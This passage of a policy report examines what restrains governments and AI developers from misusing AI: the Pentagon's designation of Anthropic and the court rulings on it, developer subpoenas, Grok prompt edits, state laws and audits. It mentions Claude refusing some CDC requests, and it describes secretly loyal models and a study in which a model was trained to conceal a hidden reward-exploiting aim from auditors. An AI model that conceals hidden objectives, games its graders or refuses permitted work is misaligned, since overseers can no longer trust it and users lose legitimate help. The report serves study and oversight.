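Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who was negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page memo warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic responded with evidence that it could do neither. The government did not rebut this evidence and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. The same evidence shows that Anthropic could have done little about a breach of its terms.

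A supplier has more power when the product needs its continuing help, as Pegasus apparently did in Poland.

### The California ruling

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To win on this point, the company had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still have won by proving it would have acted the same way without the speech.

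Officials had made their motives public, and motive is usually the hardest part of a retaliation claim to prove. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memo, the only analysis behind the designation, listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen.

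The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly. Lin did not accept this. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top secret work and recorded no supply chain concern. Officials raised the risk only after the dispute became public.

Lin also found officials' later conduct inconsistent with a real fear that Anthropic was a saboteur. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

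Lin also found that the designation broke the law Hegseth had cited, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Congress passed it in 2010 to deal with the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read this as covering secret acts such as planting malicious code, which are quite different from a supplier openly insisting on contract terms.

Hegseth also skipped required steps. He had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters to Congress did not do so. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with the company.

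Lin's order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. It protects a supplier from punishment for criticising the government, but does not let the supplier restrict how the government uses another company's AI. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The other designation rested on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged it in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the Pentagon obtained AI during the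 war with Iran.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The act covers the risk that "any person" could sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the surrounding words limited "manipulate" to acts with a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, disagreed, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Under the majority's reading, Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever its reasons.

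The majority was therefore worried about refusals Anthropic had trained into the model, which would have worked even if the company had no access to Pentagon computers. Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Two incidents supported this worry. Claude had refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and there had been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation. Lin had given both much less weight. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked questions about the military operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

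The majority also found no link between Anthropic's speech and the designation, because the Pentagon had tolerated years of the company's advocacy and kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI. The majority concluded that the designation came about because Anthropic refused a contract term.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
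|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | One afterwards was enough |
| Result | The court struck down the designation and blocked the wider bans | The designation stands |

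The two readings can both be right because the statutes are worded differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the appeals court did not dispute Lin's view that Anthropic had acted without bad intent. The findings on motive are harder to reconcile, but the courts may have been judging different acts. The D.C. Circuit reviewed the Pentagon's decision to remove Claude from its own supply chain, which a contract dispute could explain. Lin also reviewed the order for every federal agency to stop using Claude and the boycott by contractors. A disagreement over military use does not explain why an arts agency had to comply.

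Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). Henderson argued that "otherwise manipulate" covers only subversive or deceptive acts, like the sabotage mentioned before it. Under a broader reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

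Lawyers say the majority's reading could cover other suppliers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) gives the examples of a logistics company that refuses to send employees into a war zone without enough protection and a cloud provider that would cut off a customer for not paying.

Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among those who filed in support, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no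 legal question important enough for the full court, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Full courts rarely grant such requests, though the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling may improve Anthropic's chances.

Both rulings are in force for now. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the surviving designation as binding. Its reach is unclear because by mid-October the Pentagon had not posted the formal order needed to apply the exclusion broadly. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers in the California case had said that the designation there would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. A cautious contractor may still drop Claude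 completely, because that is simpler than proving which employees used it for what.

### Who should decide

The government's main argument is that a supplier that can forbid lawful uses has some power over national defence without answering to voters, unlike the elected president, who commands the military. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. People could die if the Pentagon had to make such a call during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

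Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline to do business with it, but he objects to a supplier of essential AI selling its product while keeping control over lawful military uses.

Michael has since described a broader disagreement, saying in a November television interview that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That account is hard to reconcile with the court record, in which Anthropic had agreed to drop everything except the two prohibitions.

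Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The option to buy elsewhere answers most of the democratic objection as long as other suppliers exist. But if every capable company insisted on the same terms, those companies would in effect be setting military policy.

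A third view is that Congress should set the limits. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, has argued in Lawfare that neither the Pentagon nor a company should write the rules for military AI. Voters can remove legislators, and a statute would apply to every supplier. It would also give more meaning to the phrase "all lawful uses", whose limits now depend on laws that predate the technology and on how the executive branch interprets them. But Congress may not act, as it has not yet settled even whether agencies may buy location data.

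Congress would also need to know how agencies use AI, and suppliers are an obvious source. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* reports that a recent executive order requires contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks them for information. Suppliers that saw what happened to Anthropic may be careful about what they tell Congress.

### OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. In July 2026 it published principles for this work, saying that its contracts do not allow its technology to be used for "mass domestic surveillance", directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). These limits look very similar to the two that the Pentagon would not accept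 from Anthropic.

If OpenAI's limits are as strict as Anthropic's, the Pentagon punished one company for terms that it then gave to another, which would support Lin's finding that Anthropic's real offence was its public criticism. If OpenAI's limits are weaker, the Pentagon found a supplier that would permit more. Amodei took the second view in a leaked internal memo, calling the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor that had just replaced his company.

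The contract's wording matters a great deal. If a contract used the Pentagon's definition of mass domestic surveillance, which leaves out purchases of commercial data, an agency could feed millions of Americans' purchased location records into a model without breaking it. It also matters who settles disagreements about the contract's terms. OpenAI's statement says that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", and that OpenAI supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

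### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft withdrew services from a government customer. That August, *The Guardian*, with the magazines +972 and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence unit, had stored recordings of a vast number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. One source told the newspaper that when officers lacked a good enough reason to arrest someone, they looked for an excuse in the recordings. A government could look for a pretext against a political rival in the same way.

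Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Earlier that year, the company had reviewed its work for the Israeli military and reported finding no evidence that anyone had used its products to harm people. After the August article it began another review, and in September it disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had checked its own business records and not read the customer's files. He added that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not obtain, partly because it had promised its customers privacy.

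Microsoft was technically able to cut off the unit, but it learned that it had a reason to do so from journalists. Employees had also protested for months, and the company had fired several of them. Press reporting and staff protests therefore contributed much to the refusal.

The withdrawal probably didn't stop the surveillance. *The Guardian* reported that the unit moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the August article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official told the Associated Press that the decision would not damage the military's capabilities. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including for cybersecurity, so it seems to have lost little business by refusing this one use.

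### Closing accounts

AI companies can see more of what customers do when they use a model through the company's own website or servers. That is how Anthropic and OpenAI found the police and intelligence users whose accounts they closed. Those users could do little to punish an American company in return.

However, they could usually find another model. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning a group of accounts that had used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and fix code for a tool that monitored social media for protests in Western countries. The users said they had sent its reports to Chinese security services. The tool appeared to run at least partly on an open version of Meta's Llama, which anyone can download. Closing the accounts ended ChatGPT's help with the code but did not shut down the tool, much as Anthropic's ban did not shut down the finished platform in Mali.

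Unlike a refused contract, a ban can alert the targets that someone is watching them and show other companies what to look for, when the company that imposed it publishes what it found.

### What refusal costs and what it changes

Without the ban, refusing would have cost Anthropic at most a $200 million contract. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the contract's value. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about doing business with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

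Those losses were mostly forecasts, because Lin suspended the measures within a month. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The D.C. Circuit had already cited the company's rising value as a reason to doubt that the designation had hurt its reputation. But a company that depended on defence work might not have survived long enough to win in court, and its managers would know that when deciding whether to refuse.

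Lin observed that making a public example of one company deters others, in this case other AI companies and defence contractors. Trade associations told her that their members feared the same treatment. The government can therefore discourage refusals by the suppliers who are supposed to restrain it.

Punishing one supplier for refusing can make a government much more likely to find another that will comply. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts of the same size as Anthropic's. Suppose that each of the four companies independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing an abusive use. The chance that all four refuse is then 41 per cent. If seeing one company punished reduces each one's chance of refusing to 50 per cent, the chance that all four refuse falls to 6 per cent. Open models weaken this restraint further, because a government can run them without asking anyone.

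A supplier's refusal can help restrain a government even if a substitute exists. The Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove Claude, and according to Freedom Bunker it continued to use Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. That suggests Claude was hard to replace quickly, and an official who needs to discredit a rival before an election may not have six months. A replacement may also be less capable. The lawsuits also forced the government to disclose its memo and emails, which the public would not have seen if Anthropic had signed.

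None of this shows that Anthropic prevented any surveillance. The Pentagon said it did not plan any, and outsiders cannot see how the department uses its current models. Anthropic cannot either, because it lost its place in military systems.

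## What restrains a developer that acts for itself

A developer that wants to use its own models against someone has no supplier to refuse it. Its usage policy binds its customers, but the developer can ignore the policy when it acts for itself. The likely targets are critics, regulators and candidates who want stricter rules on AI.

### Means that only a developer has

People tell chatbots about draft articles, legal troubles and illnesses, and the companies store much of it. A company could search these records to learn what a reporter was working on. In November 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to give *The New York Times* and other plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Willison (2025) quotes a letter in which OpenAI objected that it knew of no other court that had ordered the release of personal information on that scale.

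A developer also controls what its model says about politics. Before each conversation, the model receives standing instructions called a system prompt. One employee can edit the prompt in minutes and change the answers millions of people get.

Executives could also sell models that are secretly loyal to them, or keep the strongest unreleased models for themselves. Forethought warns that they might cite security or productivity as the reason for restricting access.

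There is no public evidence that an AI developer has searched a critic's conversations for political reasons, used an unreleased model against a rival, or sold a model with a secret loyalty. The documented cases involve lawyers, campaign money and edited prompts.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, over its plan to become a for-profit business. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (The Verge, October 2025) reports that OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits during the case. One was Encode, which had three full-time employees and had worked on SB 53, California's safety law for the most advanced AI models. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, says in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) that a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his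 home as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, so OpenAI had a reason to ask about Encode's links to him. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, which is very critical of the company, reproduces all nine requests. Five concerned contact with Musk or others whom OpenAI suspected of backing its critics. But OpenAI also asked for the names of all Encode's funders and for every document Encode had about SB 53, which was not yet law.

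Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoena a routine step in litigation. He said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and that lawyers normally begin with broad wording and then negotiate. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. But the company had asked the governor to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency. Calvin says this could have exempted OpenAI from the bill's main requirements.

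Kwon's explanation is weaker for the Midas Project, a watchdog group whose founder, Tyler Johnston, says it had no part in Musk's case. Johnston says the subpoena in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. Kwon replied that the group had campaigned on Musk's side of the restructuring issue and that OpenAI wanted to know who was paying for it.

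OpenAI used a subpoena here, not AI, and a subpoena gives its target a chance to resist. Encode objected and handed over nothing, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Calvin also uses OpenAI's products. Nothing suggests that the company searched its own records for his conversations, but if it had, he would not have known there was anything to object to.

The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which became law that September. In August, a magistrate judge had also blocked OpenAI from seeking more evidence about Musk's offer to buy the company and any role Meta played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). But the subpoenas still hurt the groups. Insurers refused to cover the Midas Project, and Encode would have paid thousands of dollars or more in legal fees if its lawyers had not worked for free.

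AI could make this tactic much cheaper. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, warns that OpenAI will soon have exclusive access to fleets of AI lawyers. A company could then send a small charity new demands every week, and the charity would still have to pay people to answer them.

### Spending against candidates

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, wrote the RAISE Act, his state's law on advanced AI, and ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light regulation, spent about $8 million against him in the Democratic primary. The group's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Groups that favour stricter rules, including one that Anthropic backs, spent $19 million supporting Bores.

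Micah Lasher won with 39 per cent of the vote, promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores, and told both companies that he would not take direction from them. The money may not have decided the race. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that observers had expected Lasher to win and that former mayor Michael Bloomberg had given $10 million to help him.

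The spending may have mattered more as a warning. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted other politicians to see that it would target anyone who pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input. Fortune (2026) reported that Bores had also said the attacks would deter other lawmakers. A company's backers were trying to deter the people who might hold it to account. Anthropic's allies sent a friendlier message, that legislators who led on regulation could count on support, but they too were trying to influence the company's regulators.

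Neither group needed AI for this, since money and advertisements were enough. The spending was legal and mostly public, and voters decided the elections. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found no sign that future candidates would retreat from AI safety. After the November elections, the newsletter Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. However, election results don't show whether any legislators quietly dropped a bill to avoid becoming the next target.

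### Changes to Grok's instructions

Many people use Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, on the social network X. In February 2025 users discovered an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or President Trump spread misinformation. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change in both cases.

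In July xAI itself instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Grok then posted antisemitic messages, some praising Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction.

AI was the tool in all three cases. The February change comes closest to the abuse of power this report covers, because it shielded the company's owner, then a senior adviser to the president, from criticism. The other two affected what Grok said about politics without singling out a rival.

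Outsiders cannot check xAI's claim that the first two changes were unauthorised. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what happened to the staff responsible for the May change. If the claim is true, one employee could alter the politics of a major chatbot without approval.

After the May incident, xAI published Grok's prompts and promised to review changes to them. Publication makes a repeat of the February change easier to spot, but it does not reveal bias that a developer introduces through training. People noticed these changes because the results were crude. A model that was only slightly more negative about one senator might go unnoticed for months.

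### Privacy, hacking and election law

Technology companies have searched their own records to find out who was talking to the press. In 2012 Microsoft read a blogger's Hotmail messages to identify an employee who had leaked software. When this became public in 2014, the company said its terms allowed the search, but within days it promised to refer such cases to the police. In 2022 ByteDance, then the owner of TikTok, admitted that staff had used journalists' location data to look for their sources, and fired four employees. Neither search depended on AI, but a language model could read far more messages than Microsoft's investigators.

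US law does little to stop a developer from using its customers' chats against political rivals. Computer-intrusion law forbids breaking into someone else's system, but a developer keeps its chat records on servers it controls. The Stored Communications Act restricts when some companies may give customers' messages to others, but it largely exempts a provider's own access. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, but it has to learn of the breach first. European law is stricter, giving political opinions special protection and allowing fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue.

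An executive who used an internal model to hack a critic's phone would be committing a crime. Unlike a president, the executive would have no official immunity, so the threat of prosecution should be stronger.

Election law bars companies from giving money directly to federal candidates but lets them spend unlimited amounts independently of campaigns. It is unclear whether a developer that adjusted its chatbot's answers about a candidate would have to report that as campaign spending. The company could also argue that the answers were its own protected speech.

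### Three state laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers of "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models, to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
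| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Covers political misuse as such | No | No | No |

The laws focus on "catastrophic risk". California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model that escapes control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois's definition virtually identical to those of the other two states.

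A search of one journalist's conversations falls far below this threshold. The definition also excludes some abuses because a person directs them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law does not cover a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however large. If an executive ordered a model to break into every legislator's email, SB 53 might not cover the attack, though other laws would forbid it.

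The laws could apply indirectly to secret loyalties. Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased models from unauthorised modification, including by insiders, and how they manage the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. In California, a company that breaks its own plan faces a fine of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be fined. An executive with the power to approve changes could also say that the modification was authorised.

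California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. The reports may help officials, but customers and voters will see only summaries without the companies' names. Only the state attorney general can sue to collect California's fines, and New York State Senate documents show that the RAISE Act likewise gives victims no right to sue. Illinois will make more information public by requiring developers to publish a redacted copy of each audit report, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

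In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model, which OpenAI disputes (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The complaint concerned safety measures rather than politics, but it suggests that the subpoena had not silenced the group.

Congress may go further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a redrafted federal bill that would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Those audits might reveal a secret loyalty that one model was passing to the next. The incoming Democratic majority has also promised to investigate AI companies, and a committee with subpoena power could ask about political misuse even if no statute covers it.

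### The auditors promised to the White House

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so they will hire auditors before those standards exist.

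The commitments are voluntary. An auditor that a company pays and can replace has some reason to avoid embarrassing its executives, and an internal safety team works for the people it might need to investigate. How far the commitments restrain a company depends largely on whether the standards mention political misuse and on who receives the auditors' findings. If only the White House sees them, an administration with its own rivals could use a damaging report to pressure the company instead of getting the problem corrected.

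### Checking models for secret loyalties

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors can find a hidden aim in a model. They trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score AI answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know about this aim then investigated the model. Three found the aim. The fourth, which could only send the model questions as a customer would, did not.

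An outside auditor would therefore need much more than a customer's access. The successful teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data. An executive who had planted a secret loyalty in a model could remove the evidence from the training data before an auditor saw it, and would probably hide the loyalty better than researchers who wanted to run a fair test.

Forethought recommends that auditors examine the training code as well, and that several independent groups test each model. It wants security strong enough to stop a company's own senior executives from tampering with models. It also wants developers to share their most capable systems with several outside groups to prevent exclusive access.

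Companies could also require several people to approve changes to a model. If three engineers decide independently, and each has a 70 per cent chance of approving an improper change, all three will approve it about 34 per cent of the time. But if one executive hired them all and can replace anyone who objects, the figure could be much higher. An approver from outside the company would be a stronger safeguard, as would a log that executives cannot edit and outsiders can read.

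Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but argues that they would still help because some leaders will consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity.

### Employees who object

Staff have sometimes forced OpenAI to change its policies. In May 2024 reporters revealed that departing employees risked losing their shares in the company unless they promised never to criticise it. Current and former staff were angry, and within about a week, without any court action, OpenAI dropped the threat and released most of those who had made the promise from it. This is unusually clear evidence that exposure changed how a developer treated its critics.

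Employees can also use their power to protect an executive from supervision. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, whose job was to supervise the chief executive, fired Sam Altman from that post. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. The threat worked, and Altman returned within five days.

During the dispute over the subpoenas, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that speaking up might put his career at risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports his argument that abuses of power grow from many small, borderline decisions that nobody challenges. OpenAI did not fire him, but in February 2026 it dissolved his team and made him chief futurist. There is no evidence that his objection led the company to withdraw a subpoena.

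In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said they had committed a "breach of trust" by breaking its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI says the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

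The public evidence does not show who is right. A company needs to protect confidential information, but it could use a confidentiality rule selectively to remove people who criticise it. Comparing how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar information would help show whether it did so here, but only OpenAI has those records. The three researchers also wrote that the way the company communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. If they are right, staff may now be less likely to report a political abuse, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

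SB 53 might not protect someone in Korbak's position even if his account is accurate. The law covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior or a colleague with the authority to investigate, and METR is none of these. It gives extra protection to employees whose job is to address the most serious safety risks, but excludes contractors. An employee who discovered an illegal search of a critic's conversations could report it to a government agency under California's general whistleblower law, but that law would not protect the employee if the search were legal. The state fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so the employee's lawsuit is a bigger threat to a company.

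### Customers who could leave

No one appears to have published a count of the customers who left OpenAI over the subpoenas or xAI over the changes to Grok. Sales figures would not show how many did, because both companies were growing quickly and releasing new models, and people change products for many reasons.

Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 did not deter the Pentagon, which announced its contract with xAI less than a week later. Even people with a direct grievance may keep using a product that works well. When Calvin accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics, he added that he still used its products and found them valuable.
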